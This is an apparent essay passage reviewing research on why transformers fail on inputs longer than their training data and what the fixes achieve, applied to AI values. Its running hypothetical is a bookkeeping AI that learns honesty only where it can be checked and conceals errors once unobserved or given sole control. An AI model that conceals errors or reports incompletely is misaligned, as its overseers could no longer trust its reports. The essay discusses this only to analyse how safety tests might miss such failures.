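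Unseen positions matter only if the input is longer than any in training. A bookkeeping system that has run for weeks might fail to find its instruction to report mistakes once its record is longer than any it trained on. But it would probably also fail to find the right invoices, so someone would notice the malfunction. A larger sum of money or a lower chance of discovery doesn't make the input longer, so it adds no unseen positions.

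A shortage of layers could impair moral judgment. To decide whether a statement is misleading, a model may have to work out who will read it, what they already believe and what they will conclude. A model that answers in a single pass might run out of layers before it finishes and fall back on a rough rule, such as treating every literally true statement as honest. This would be a reasoning error, and letting the model write out its reasoning might correct it.

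Learning to stop at the lengths seen in training could also make an AI system's reports incomplete. If no set of accounts in training contained more than five errors, the system might report five and then stop, however many it had found. Everything in its report would be true, but an auditor who discovered the remaining errors could easily mistake the omission for concealment.

Diluted attention could weaken values that depend on an instruction in the prompt. Suppose a system's prompt contains one instruction to report every error and a growing number of requests to keep the accounts tidy. Under the simplified formula, the system's decision would flip once the requests outweighed the instruction, even though its attention to the instruction had been declining smoothly. Values that training built into the network's weights would be less vulnerable, because they don't depend on finding one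 particular line.

Shortcuts have the most direct counterpart in AI values, where a model could learn the rule "be honest where someone could check". The sorting experiments make this possibility more troubling, because models trained on the same data had identical test scores but different flaws, depending only on their starting weights. If training for honesty works similarly, a developer could not assume that a second training run produced the same values as the first. The connectivity experiments suggest how training could favor the wrong rule. If graders reward correct answers to questions that the system cannot work out honestly, they may strengthen a habit of guessing what graders want to hear.

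A shortcut in a system's values could appear gradually or suddenly, depending on how the system's circumstances change. If errors that only the system could find became slightly more common each month, it would gradually conceal more of them, just as sorting mistakes increase gradually with longer lists. But if the company dismissed its auditors and gave the system sole control of the accounts, nearly every error could become uncheckable on the same day, and concealment could rise sharply.

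## Whether the fixes remove the collapse or move it further out

Researchers have pushed the collapse on addition far past the training length. Zhou and colleagues list extension ratios of 1.0 to 1.5 from four 2023 papers. Their own best model reached 2.5 in early 2024, and two methods published that May reached 6 or more. A larger ratio could mean that a model has learned to add numbers of any length, or only that it now fails at a greater length. To tell which, we need to know how each fix works and what its designers had to know in advance.

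### Encodings for unfamiliar positions

One family of fixes changes the positional encoding. ALiBi lowers the attention score between tokens i and j in proportion to their distance, by adding

b(i, j) = −r|i − j|

where r is a fixed positive number. The formula works at any distance and suits ordinary text, in which nearby words usually matter most. But a model adding two 100-digit numbers has to attend to a digit about 100 tokens back, which ALiBi penalizes heavily. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, note that it also struggles to copy strings longer than those in training.

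Randomized positions deal with vectors that training never reached. Each training example gets position numbers drawn in increasing order from a range longer than any test input. A three-token example might use positions 12, 87 and 240, so the model has already trained on high positions when a long input arrives. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), this method and several later designs improve transformers on only some tasks in a standard set, and the best of them reach 64.5% on binary addition.

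Another option is to use no positional encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that this beat several encodings on simple algorithmic tasks, but their extension ratio on addition was 1.125, equivalent to nine digits after training on eight. Zhou and colleagues got much better results with an encoding called FIRE, which divides the logarithm of the distance between two tokens by the logarithm of the current position in the sequence and passes this ratio through a small network. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so the network receives values in the same range for long sums as for short ones.

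### Labels for the columns

Unlike these encodings, index hints mark which digits belong in the same column. They put the same letter in front of matching digits, so 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. The model can then find the right digits by looking for a letter instead of counting positions.

Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with FIRE, randomized positions and answers written with the units digit first. Without the hints, none of the four encodings tested worked beyond 40 digits, and models with FIRE or no encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were in the training data.

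The effects of the other ingredients depended on how they were combined, so a fix that works in one model can damage another. Randomized positions helped FIRE a great deal but made another encoding, KerpleLog, much worse. Random spaces between the digits slightly helped two encodings and badly hurt the other two.

### The best of ten runs

The accuracy of over 98% at 100 digits comes from the best of ten runs. All ten used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Every run reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy up to 40 digits. For longer sums, *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* reports results ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

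Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the data. Changing only the order changed the results considerably, although some starting weights did well with every ordering. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training, so it could depend on exactly when training stopped. A developer who could test only up to 40 digits could not have told which runs would do well on longer sums.

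Making the model larger didn't solve this. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits and beat one with 268 million. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, made success slightly more likely but didn't guarantee it.

The mistakes give some reason for optimism. In all but two runs, which had almost no correct answers and are excluded here, over 90% of the errors at 100 digits were single wrong digits, spread fairly evenly along the number. Most of the FIRE models seem to have learned to add, with occasional slips, while models with the other encodings lost track of where the sum started or ended and stopped too early. But the FIRE models' slips must have become more common past the training length. At a constant error rate per digit, a model that got 50% of 100-digit sums right would get only 76% right at 40 digits, and these models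 were perfect at 40.

### Building the columns into the encoding

Index hints double the length of the text, and the model must write the hints as well as the digits. The two methods from May 2024 moved the labels into the positional encoding. Abacus embeddings, introduced in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, number each digit by its place within its own number, so all units digits share one vector and all tens digits share another. Position coupling also gives matching digits the same position number. In training, both methods start the numbering at a random point, which exposes the model to high positions even in short sums.

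Models with Abacus embeddings, trained on sums of up to 20 digits, reached up to 99% accuracy at 100 digits and could solve sums of up to 120 digits. Models with position coupling, trained on up to 30 digits, stayed above 95% accuracy up to 200 digits. The Abacus accuracy is an average of three runs and the position coupling accuracy is a median of eight, so these methods were much more reliable than the earlier recipe.

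Both methods still have a built-in limit, because the model learns a separate vector for each position. In the standard Abacus setup, the numbering starts somewhere between 1 and 100, so a 20-digit number reaches position 119 at most, and a final carry can add a digit at position 120. The longest length the paper claims to solve is also 120 digits. Designers can raise the limit, but only before training.

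*Position Coupling* set its limit at 200 digits and varied the training length:

| Trained up to | Reliable up to | Extension ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits | 7.0 |
| 20 digits | 135 digits | 6.75 |
| 30 digits | 200 digits (the limit) | At least 6.7 |
| 40 digits | 200 digits (the limit) | At least 5 |

The models trained on 10 and 20 digits became unreliable well before 200, although they had vectors for all the positions they needed. Something else still limited them. It was not a lack of capacity, because the paper proves that a transformer with one layer and coupled positions can add numbers of up to

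2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where d is the number of values in each token's vector. For d = 57, that is over a million digits. Such a network exists, but training doesn't necessarily find it. Models with six layers did slightly worse than smaller ones, and the paper suspects that their extra capacity made shortcuts easier to learn.

From each run, the researchers also kept the version with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, so they used correct answers at the longest test length to decide which version to test. This is easy for addition, but a developer could not do the same for a bookkeeping system's reports of errors that only the system can find.

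The gains also depended on the task. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* trained models to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. With Abacus embeddings, accuracy was 69% when the numbers had up to 30 digits but 10% when the lists had up to 30 numbers. When both limits were raised, the best combination of encodings scored 4%. Labeling the columns helps a model compare two long numbers but doesn't help it much in keeping track of many numbers.

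### Writing out the steps

A scratchpad makes each step simpler, though it doesn't help if the model makes mistakes in the steps themselves, as Anil and colleagues' parity models did. Hou and colleagues designed a format in which each line is a copy of the previous one with a small change. They call it a Turing Program, after the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. In this format, 57 + 68 becomes:

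- 5h + 6i (1, 5)
- f + g (1, 25)
- 125

The letters stand for the digits the model is adding (a for 0, b for 1, and so on), and the brackets hold the carry and the answer so far. Used digits disappear from the next line, so the model always works at the end of each number. The researchers paired this format with an encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which was already known to work well for copying. Hard-ALiBi restricts some attention heads to the last few tokens and gives the others no positional information.

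After training on up to 50 digits, the model reached 98% accuracy at 100 digits on addition and 97% on multiplying a long number by a one-digit or three-digit number. It also learned to perform stochastic gradient descent, a method of fitting a formula to data one example at a time, and scored 95% on 80 examples after training on up to 50. Transformers trained to imitate random Turing machines on inputs of 50 tokens also worked on inputs of over 100. Results still varied with the starting weights, but less than in Zhou and colleagues' work.

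Any computable procedure can run on a Turing machine, so the format could in principle cover any algorithm. But someone has to know the procedure well enough to write out every line. The format also relies on copying, which can fail on longer strings. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* describes a transformer that copied strings 20 times as long as those in training. The transformer looked for the previous place where the last few symbols occurred and wrote the symbol that followed them. If the string being copied contains those symbols twice, this method can continue from the wrong place, and repeats are more common in longer strings.

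In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) found that combining two fixes helped transformers compute parity on longer inputs. Without written steps, accuracy fell to 50% just past the training length. Some models that wrote out their steps kept working up to 35 bits, and adding position coupling made them nearly perfect up to 100 bits.

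The same combination worked for adding several numbers at once. Models trained on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits were at least 90% accurate with 30 numbers of 30 digits. Models with the same scratchpad but a different encoding, or no encoding, failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits. For multiplication, training covered two 10-digit numbers, and accuracy was at least 78% for a 20-digit number times a 15-digit one. The researchers had to design a separate scratchpad for each task.

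### Using the same layers more times

Fan and colleagues trained looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on inputs shorter than 20 symbols, using more repetitions for longer problems. The models stayed nearly perfect past 40 bits on parity, and ten symbols past the training length on binary addition and copying. Training didn't require intermediate steps, but the researchers had to choose tasks with a known repetitive solution and supply the number of repetitions for each problem. They also supplied this number in the main tests. The models could instead stop at the repetition where confidence in the answer was highest, but on some tasks this worked less well when the stopping point was chosen for a single problem than for a batch of problems of the same length.

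More recent results show that this method is still far from removing the limit. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which five people hold colored balls and swap them in pairs. After training on 2 to 10 swaps, the models had to name the color each person ended up with.

| Model | 11 to 19 swaps | 20 to 40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 12 layers | 38.1% | 0% |
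| Looped, one small layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped, four larger layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |

At 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped models scored close to chance. Running them for more repetitions helped somewhat but didn't prevent the failure. Jung and colleagues conclude that making looped models larger extends the range but doesn't remove the limit.

They also varied the positional encoding and how the input described each swap. All three versions of the small looped model scored 100% inside the training range. At 11 to 19 swaps, the version with no positional encoding and one token per swap scored 90.6%. Adding an absolute encoding lowered the score to 18.0%, and also describing each swap in a short sentence lowered it to 0.3%. Real tasks rarely represent each event as a single token.

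### Learning from its own answers

A different approach changes only the training. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) started with a standard transformer without positional encoding that could add numbers of up to 16 digits. In each round, the model answered sums one digit longer than before, and the researchers trained it on those answers as if they were correct. It eventually reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits. The same method extended copying from 10 symbols to over 120.

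This depends on the model being mostly right one step past its training range. On harder tasks it often isn't, so it trains on its own wrong answers and makes more mistakes in the next round, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. After seven rounds of training on multiplication, starting from five-digit numbers, the model multiplied two six-digit numbers correctly only 13.7% of the time.

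Two filters improved this. One discarded answers that were much shorter than the others, because most wrong answers had left out steps. The other kept an answer only if at least four of five models, trained from different starting weights, agreed on it. On problems with a five-digit and a six-digit number, single models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the models became nearly perfect up to nine digits by nine. A faster schedule reached perfect accuracy at ten by ten, but how far to go in each round was set using test results that would not normally be available. For addition written in the ordinary order, the length filter alone was enough to take models from 10 digits to 70 with over 98% accuracy.

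The extension ratio is hard to interpret here. For addition, it is about 6 when measured from the longest sums for which the researchers supplied correct answers. But by the end, the model has trained on sums nearly as long as the test sums, so it never has to extrapolate far. The distance it could reliably extrapolate grew from round to round, which suggests the later models had learned something closer to the general rule.

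Voting removes mistakes that differ between models, but not ones they share. If five bookkeeping systems had all learned to be honest only where someone could check, they would all conceal an error that nobody could find, and voting would keep that answer. Repetition wouldn't correct it either. In the addition experiments, models got worse over time at problems they had answered wrongly, because they had memorized the wrong answers.

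### Borrowing length from a related task

Longer training examples can help even if they come from another task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on addition with up to 16 digits while also training them on related tasks with up to 32. One pair of related tasks was adding each column without carrying and marking where the carries occur. Models trained only on addition failed past 16 digits, while the best jointly trained models could add numbers with up to about 32. The researchers call this length generalization transfer.

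Transfer required a particular kind of similarity between the two tasks. Training on copying the first number from a longer sum did not improve addition, so seeing longer inputs wasn't enough. When transfer succeeded, the two tasks tended to rely on the same attention heads. Transfer varied widely between five sets of starting weights and fluctuated during training. Accuracy stayed low past 32 digits, where neither task had examples.

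Training on ordinary text also helped. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, saved at different points in its original training. The later versions did better on sums and mazes longer than those used in fine-tuning. This is roughly what we would expect if the hopeful argument about values is right, since that argument relies on broad training to supply concepts that narrow training would not.

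But combining tasks can also hurt performance. Nevermann and Gros trained models on two kinds of delayed copying at once. With a rotary encoding, this mostly made the models worse at each task when the delays were unfamiliar. With ALiBi or no encoding, it usually helped at moderate distances and hurt at larger ones. In one case it reduced accuracy even at delays the model had trained on.

### How far each fix reached

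The table lists the main results. Where a model had to handle two kinds of growth, both must increase together to reach the stated size.

| Fix | Task | Trained up to | Reached | Accuracy | Extension ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, randomized positions and index hints | Addition | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98%, best of ten runs | 2.5 |
| Abacus embeddings | Addition | 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99%, mean of three runs | 5 |
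| Position coupling | Addition | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95%, median of eight runs | 6.7 |
| Turing Programs | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% | 2 |
| Written steps with position coupling | Adding several numbers | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits | At least 90%, median | 3 |
| Looped layers | Parity | Under 20 bits | Over 40 bits | Near-perfect | About 2 |
| Looped layers | Ball swaps | 10 swaps | 19 swaps | 99.4% | 1.9 |
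| Self-improvement | Addition | 16 digits | 100 digits | Near-perfect | 6.3 |
| Self-improvement | Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 10 by 10 digits | 100% | 2 |
| Longer related task | Addition | 16 digits | About 32 digits | Varies widely by run | About 2 |

Position coupling with at least 30 training digits, and self-improvement on copying and on addition with the units first, stayed reliable at every length the researchers tried, so their limits could be far higher than the table shows. The researchers did find the new limit for looped layers on ball swaps and for training with a related task, and in both cases it was only about twice the old one.

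The most extreme result comes from *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which trained models called DFSTs from scratch on sums of up to three digits and products of numbers with up to five. Several runs succeeded at the longest lengths tested, which were 5,000 digits for addition (more than 1,600 times the training length) and 1,000 for multiplication (200 times). Gains this large are hard to describe as a slight shift in the limit. Still, success depended on the training schedule, and more training didn't always help. The paper also notes that matching the training examples doesn't by itself force a model to learn a rule that keeps working.

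Training on a wider range usually extends the range a model can handle, but not always in proportion. With position coupling, a model trained on up to 160 digits answered reliably up to 500, or 3.1 times its training length, while one trained on up to 10 digits reached 7 times its training length. Nevermann and Gros found similar diminishing returns when they widened the range of delays. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, however, the ratio rose with the training length. So a developer can't assume that doubling the tested range will double the safe range.

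### Repairs before and after a failure

One reading of this record is that collapses are engineering faults. Within about a year, researchers went from transformers that failed to add numbers one digit longer than those in training to transformers that could add numbers several times as long. They found specific causes, such as untrained positions and misaligned columns, and fixed them. The proof for coupled positions shows that nothing in the transformer's design forces it to fail at 41 digits. If values collapsed in a similar way, developers might find the cause and fix it too.

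The other reading is that each fix came after someone had seen the failure and knew the right answer. Six of the eight fixes in the table also required designers to know the structure of the task, such as which digits share a column, what each written step should contain, or how many repetitions to run. Of the other two, self-improvement needed longer problems without answers, in a known order of difficulty, and the related-task method needed longer problems with answers. The general-purpose encodings don't require knowledge of the task's structure, but on addition they achieved little without index hints.

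The equivalent of a column label for honesty is hard to identify. Self-improvement and training on related tasks seem easier to adapt, though none of these papers tests value behavior. A developer could start with accounting errors that are easy to check and gradually move to harder ones, if there were a reliable way to order them. Or the developer could train the system on old cases in which the truth came out years later, and hope that honesty there carries over to current accounts. The addition results suggest that it might carry over about as far as the old cases reach, in some training runs but not others.

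The two readings agree about failures that people can see. If an auditor catches a system concealing errors, the developers have an example to work from, and the history of work on addition suggests that they could make quick progress. The readings differ about errors that only the system could find, because the developers would need a working fix for those before they had seen the failure.

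## Whether a breaking point can be predicted from inside the tested range

Developers would need some idea of where a failure will happen to fix it in advance. Two made-up rules for strings of the letters a and b show why this is hard. The always-no rule answers "no" to every string. The 41-a rule answers "yes" only if a string contains at least 41 a's. The two rules agree on every string of up to 40 letters, because none of them can contain 41 a's. At 41 letters, they differ only on the string made entirely of a's.

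Testing slightly past 40 letters hardly helps, because there are about 2.2 trillion strings of 41 letters and only one exposes the difference. The table shows the calculated chance that a random string does so.

| Length of the string | Chance that the two rules differ on it |
|---|---|
| 40 letters | 0 |
| 41 letters | 1 in 2.2 trillion |
| 50 letters | 1 in 356,000 |
| 60 letters | 1 in 320 |
| 82 letters | 54% |

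A test with two random strings of 82 letters would have a 79% chance of exposing the difference, while a test with a billion random strings of 41 letters would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance.

To predict a breaking point, researchers therefore have to assume something about which rules a model could have learned. The main theories assume that transformers tend to learn rules that are short in a particular sense, or that a transformer's size and precision limit the rules it can represent.

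### Short programs for a transformer

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), the paper with the counting experiment, suggests that a transformer tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data. The paper measures length in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program can compare tokens and combine information from earlier positions, but it can't loop, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

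The conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, the solution must be a simple RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs. If the 41-a rule were the intended one, training on inputs of up to 40 letters would not meet the third condition, because the always-no rule is shorter and fits those inputs just as well.

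"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" presents short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols. The researchers could not write short programs for addition, parity, or copying strings with repeated symbols. Trained models handled longer inputs better on the first group of tasks than on the second. Models trained to copy up to 40 different symbols copied 50 perfectly. Models trained to find the most frequent symbol in inputs of up to 10 symbols still had a median accuracy of 50% on inputs of 60. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were five or more symbols longer than those in training.

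Seven tasks are few, and researchers already knew that addition and parity were hard. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues got better evidence by changing a task and checking whether accuracy changed as the conjecture implies. For example, writing the answer to a sum units first shortens the program. They added column labels to both versions of the task and tested 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. After training on a little over 40 digits, most models that wrote the units first got these sums right, while models that wrote the highest digit first failed.

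They also gave the most-frequent-symbol task a scratchpad that seems natural to people but requires a longer program, and accuracy fell. Varied training data also helped. Counting models did not generalize at all if every training sequence had the same length, and models that wrote the highest digit first could handle long chains of carries after training on more examples of them.

The conjecture doesn't give a breaking point or predict perfect accuracy at every length. Applying it requires knowing the intended rule, and failing to find a short program for that rule doesn't prove that none exists.

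### 137 tasks that nobody chose by hand

Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested the conjecture more broadly. Cheng automatically combined RASP-L operations to create 1,382 tasks on strings of 0s and 1s, keeping only the shortest program for each. Cheng then trained transformers on 137 tasks that had varied outputs. The models were nearly perfect on familiar lengths, but their average accuracy on longer strings was close to zero, whether the program was simple or complex. Cheng concluded that the results do not support the conjecture.

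Some of the models had learned the task but not when to stop. Cheng's format required an answer as long as the input, so a model looking for the most frequent symbol had to write it repeatedly. In this format, accuracy was 0% on inputs of 41 to 50 symbols but rose to 93% when Cheng supplied the correct length. When the answer was a single symbol, as in the 2023 experiments, accuracy was 98%. By Cheng's count, though, problems with stopping explained only about 13% of cases.

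Cheng's test also differs from the one the conjecture calls for, because it measured the length of the program that turns a whole input into a whole output, rather than the program that chooses each next symbol. Returning the input unchanged takes about the shortest whole-input program possible. But writing it out one symbol at a time means copying a string full of repeated 0s and 1s, which Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had already classed as hard. I think Cheng's results mainly show that a short RASP-L program is an unreliable predictor unless someone has worked out what the model must do at each step.

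### A guarantee without a deadline

Much of the later theory uses C-RASP, a related language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition and compare the totals. For example, to check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep, it subtracts the count of closing brackets from the count of opening ones. The difference must stay between 0 and 4 throughout and end at 0.

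Huang, Yang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under an idealized learning procedure, transformers generalize to longer inputs on the tasks that C-RASP can express. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the procedure as a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, which eventually settle on the same algorithm. The proof puts no limit on how long the inputs must become before that happens. A learner trained on ever longer strings will eventually reach 41 letters, but it can't determine in advance whether the length that matters is 41 or 41 million.

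C-RASP has nevertheless been good at predicting which tasks collapse. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on 125 tasks that required tracking the state of a simple machine. Training strings had up to 50 symbols and test strings up to 500. On tasks that C-RASP can express, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond 50 symbols. On the others, it collapsed soon after the training length. Results differed sharply even between tasks that look alike, such as strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and strings built from "ab" and "aabb".

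These results show transformers at their best. For each task, the researchers chose the model settings with the highest accuracy on the longest test strings, and their main graph shows the best run. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this favorable selection.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues also devised an efficient procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express a task of this kind, so a developer can get a forecast before training a model. The procedure needs an exact description of the intended rule.

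### How long the examples must be

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues study how long training strings must be before only the right rule fits them. Suppose we know that the intended rule takes at most c symbols to write. For each pair of rules within that limit that disagree on some string, we find the shortest string on which they disagree. The length complexity, f(c), is the length of the longest of these strings. Two rules within the limit that agree on every string up to length f(c) must therefore agree on all strings.

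An ideal learner given the correct answer for every string up to that length could eliminate each rule that gets an answer wrong from the finite list of possible rules, and be left with one that is right at every length.

Even for simple counting rules, f(c) grows quickly. The number 41 takes six binary digits to write, and a million takes 20. A rule that requires a million a's is therefore only slightly longer than the 41-a rule, but it gives the same answer as the always-no rule on every string of up to 999,999 letters.

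For C-RASP in general, however, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on f(c), even for programs of depth two, in which one count can depend on another. Their proof relies on a problem from 1900, when David Hilbert asked for a general method to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians later proved that no such method exists.

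The researchers showed how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts only strings that encode a solution. The string for 2 × 3 = 6, for example, begins with two x's, followed by three blocks. Each block has two z's and one y, plus marked copies of these letters that help the program keep count. The string therefore contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program can check that every block has as many z's as there are x's by counting and comparing.

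If the equation has no solution, this program and the always-no rule agree on every string. If it has one, they first differ at the shortest string that spells out a solution. If we could compute a limit on f(c), we would know how far to search before giving up, which would give us the method Hilbert wanted. That method can't exist, so no limit on f(c) is computable.

This theorem is about the worst pair of rules of a given size. Many pairs are easy to tell apart, and Chen, Ma and Li had already found computable limits for C-RASP programs of depth one. The theorem also assumes that the transformer does not round numbers inside attention, but real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. A transformer that rounds inside attention can count only up to some threshold and cannot tell larger totals apart.

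For transformers that round in this way, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the length complexity is computable but exponential. Strings of exponential length are always enough, and in the worst case at least one is needed. A single layer with p bits of precision can recognize strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. With 16 bits, it could match the always-no rule on every string of up to 65,535 letters and then answer yes to a string of 65,536 a's.

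The number of examples matters as well as their length. C-RASP can't express parity, and models fail on it, as expected. But if the task accepts only strings with at most 50 a's, a C-RASP program can list the allowed totals (0, 2, 4 and so on). The theory then implies that transformers should generalize, but in experiments they don't.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that the models would need far more examples. They proved that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the length of the program. The program for capped parity gets longer with every total on its list, so the number of examples could grow exponentially as the cap rises. A program that checks for more than 50 a's only has to store the number 50, and models generalized almost perfectly on that task.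 The explanation fits these results, but the exponential figure is only an upper limit, and nobody has shown that capped parity needs that many examples.

### Agreement up to a threshold

In October 2026, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn proved a related result directly for transformers of a given size in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. If two such transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings give the same answers to every string up to a certain length C, they give the same answers to strings of any length.

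We can see why with an imaginary machine that reads a string and follows both transformers at once, entering a "disagree" state as soon as their answers differ. Once attention of this kind has registered new information, later letters can't remove it, so the machine never returns to a state it has left. It can therefore change state at most C times. If a very long string leads to the "disagree" state, we can delete every letter that left the state unchanged, and the remaining letters, at most C of them, will lead there too. For the always-no and 41-a rules, the machine counts a's and ignores b's, so 41 state changes are enough.

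Henry and colleagues also proved a version for models that make occasional mistakes. If a model gets at most a share ε of random strings wrong up to a large enough length K, it gets less than 3ε wrong at every greater length. With two letters and C = 41, their formula gives K = 132 for an error rate of 1%. A model with at most that error rate up to length 132 would therefore get fewer than 3% of random strings wrong at any length, so its average accuracy could not collapse.

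Their main result concerns the balance between the number and the length of training examples. Let s be the number of different letters and N the number of random training strings of up to K letters. With high probability, the error rate on longer strings is at most a constant divided by

N × P(K)

where P(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. For two letters and C = 41, P(K) is the chance shown in the table for the always-no and 41-a rules. Below length C it is zero, so no number of examples gives a guarantee. Between C and sC, here 41 and 82 letters, the number of examples needed falls by a factor of at least sᶜ/2, or about 1.1 trillion. Beyond that, extra length adds little, and more examples help more.

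Henry and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on three kinds of task, such as checking whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and tested them at five times the training length. Longer training strings could greatly reduce the number of examples needed, roughly as the theory describes. More complex tasks required longer strings and more of them. Model size made relatively little difference, although in theory a larger model can represent more rival rules.

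### What the theorems assume

Developers don't train models the way these theorems assume. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues analyze a learner that has the right answer for every string up to some length and fits them all perfectly. Henry and colleagues consider one learner that picks any model that fits the examples and another that tries random weights until the model fits. They chose the random search as a rough stand-in for ordinary training's apparent bias toward some solutions over others. They also assume that a transformer of the same kind can represent the intended rule, an assumption that excludes parity.

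The negative results are more robust because they assume an idealized learner. If a learner with perfect data needs very long strings to rule out every wrong rule, ordinary training on shorter strings can't guarantee the right one. It may still find the right rule by favoring some rules over others, as seems to have happened with the best addition models. The positive results are less secure, because a guarantee for an ideal learner may not hold for a real one.

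The thresholds are also far too large to use. One of the two formulas for C contains a term whose base is the number of different values the computer can store and whose exponent is one more than the number of values in each attention head's vectors. With 16-bit numbers and 64 values per head, that term alone exceeds 10³⁰⁰. The other formula lacks this term but grows very fast with the number of different tokens, and C is the smaller of the two results. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their theory predicts how the requirements grow but can't yet give realistic figures for particular models.

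### New combinations that aren't really new

Testers can also overestimate how far a test goes beyond the training data. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to short strings. The operations included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and returning the most frequent letter. They then tested the models on sequences that the models had not seen in training.

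Different sequences of operations can have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most frequent letter gives the same result as finding that letter first and then sorting. The researchers varied the share of new test sequences that were equivalent in this way to a training sequence. For models trained only on final answers, accuracy on the test sequences rose from 0% when none had an equivalent in training to roughly 80% when all did.

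In these figures, two sequences count as equivalent if they give the same output for at least 1% of inputs. The table shows the results when Pruthi and colleagues required closer matches. Its first row differs somewhat from the figures in their main graph.

| Share of inputs on which outputs must match | Accuracy with no equivalents in training | Accuracy when all have equivalents |
|---|---|---|
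| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

A tester who checked the training data only for near-perfect matches would have concluded that the models were 84% accurate on entirely new combinations. Most of that accuracy disappeared when the researchers also removed partial matches.

In another experiment, the operations were random letter substitutions, which almost never produce equivalent sequences. Models trained only on final answers scored zero on new sequences, while models trained to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences with the same number of operations as in training. But accuracy fell steadily for both types of model as operations appeared more often in positions where they had been rare in training. A developer who has a good idea of what inputs the model will receive in use can calculate this mismatch without running the model.

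Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a larger pretrained model, to predict the output of programs. Adding equivalent programs to the training data raised accuracy substantially, while accuracy on functions without equivalents improved only slightly.

### More tests or longer ones

These papers do not discuss safety tests, so I am inferring what they imply for the bookkeeping system. Suppose the system conceals errors only after its log contains 41 signs that nobody is checking its work, and each log entry has a 50% chance of containing such a sign. A developer who can review 100,000 entries could run 2,500 tests of 40 entries each or about 1,200 tests of 82. The concealment would never appear in the shorter tests, but it would appear in about 54% of the longer ones.

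Predicting a breaking point depends on choosing the right kind of length, which in Anil and colleagues' parity experiment was the number of 1s. If the bookkeeping system shows warning signs only when large sums of money are involved, a long test with small sums would miss them. Developers could guard against this by making a few tests much harder in each of several ways, instead of adding thousands of familiar ones.

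They would also need to check that a new test requires more than a response the system has already learned. A case about a hidden invoice and one about a hidden expense claim may differ in every detail, but the system could handle both with the same learned response. Passing a thousand such variations would then be weak evidence about what the system does when it has sole control of the accounts.

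The theorems describe worst cases, which can be extremely rare, so they don't give the probability that an AI system's values will fail. The proof that no computable limit exists relies on rules that encode equations, and there is no particular reason to expect training for honesty to produce anything like them. The theorems can't certify good values either, because they apply to rules defined exactly for every possible string, and nobody has defined honesty that way.

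Researchers have to train many models to estimate how often training produces the wrong rule, then count how many learned it, as Gatmiry and colleagues did for sorting. They could do this because they had lists on which the two sorting methods gave different answers. Cases that would distinguish plain honesty from "be honest where someone could check" are much harder to set up.

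## Whether large pretrained models still collapse

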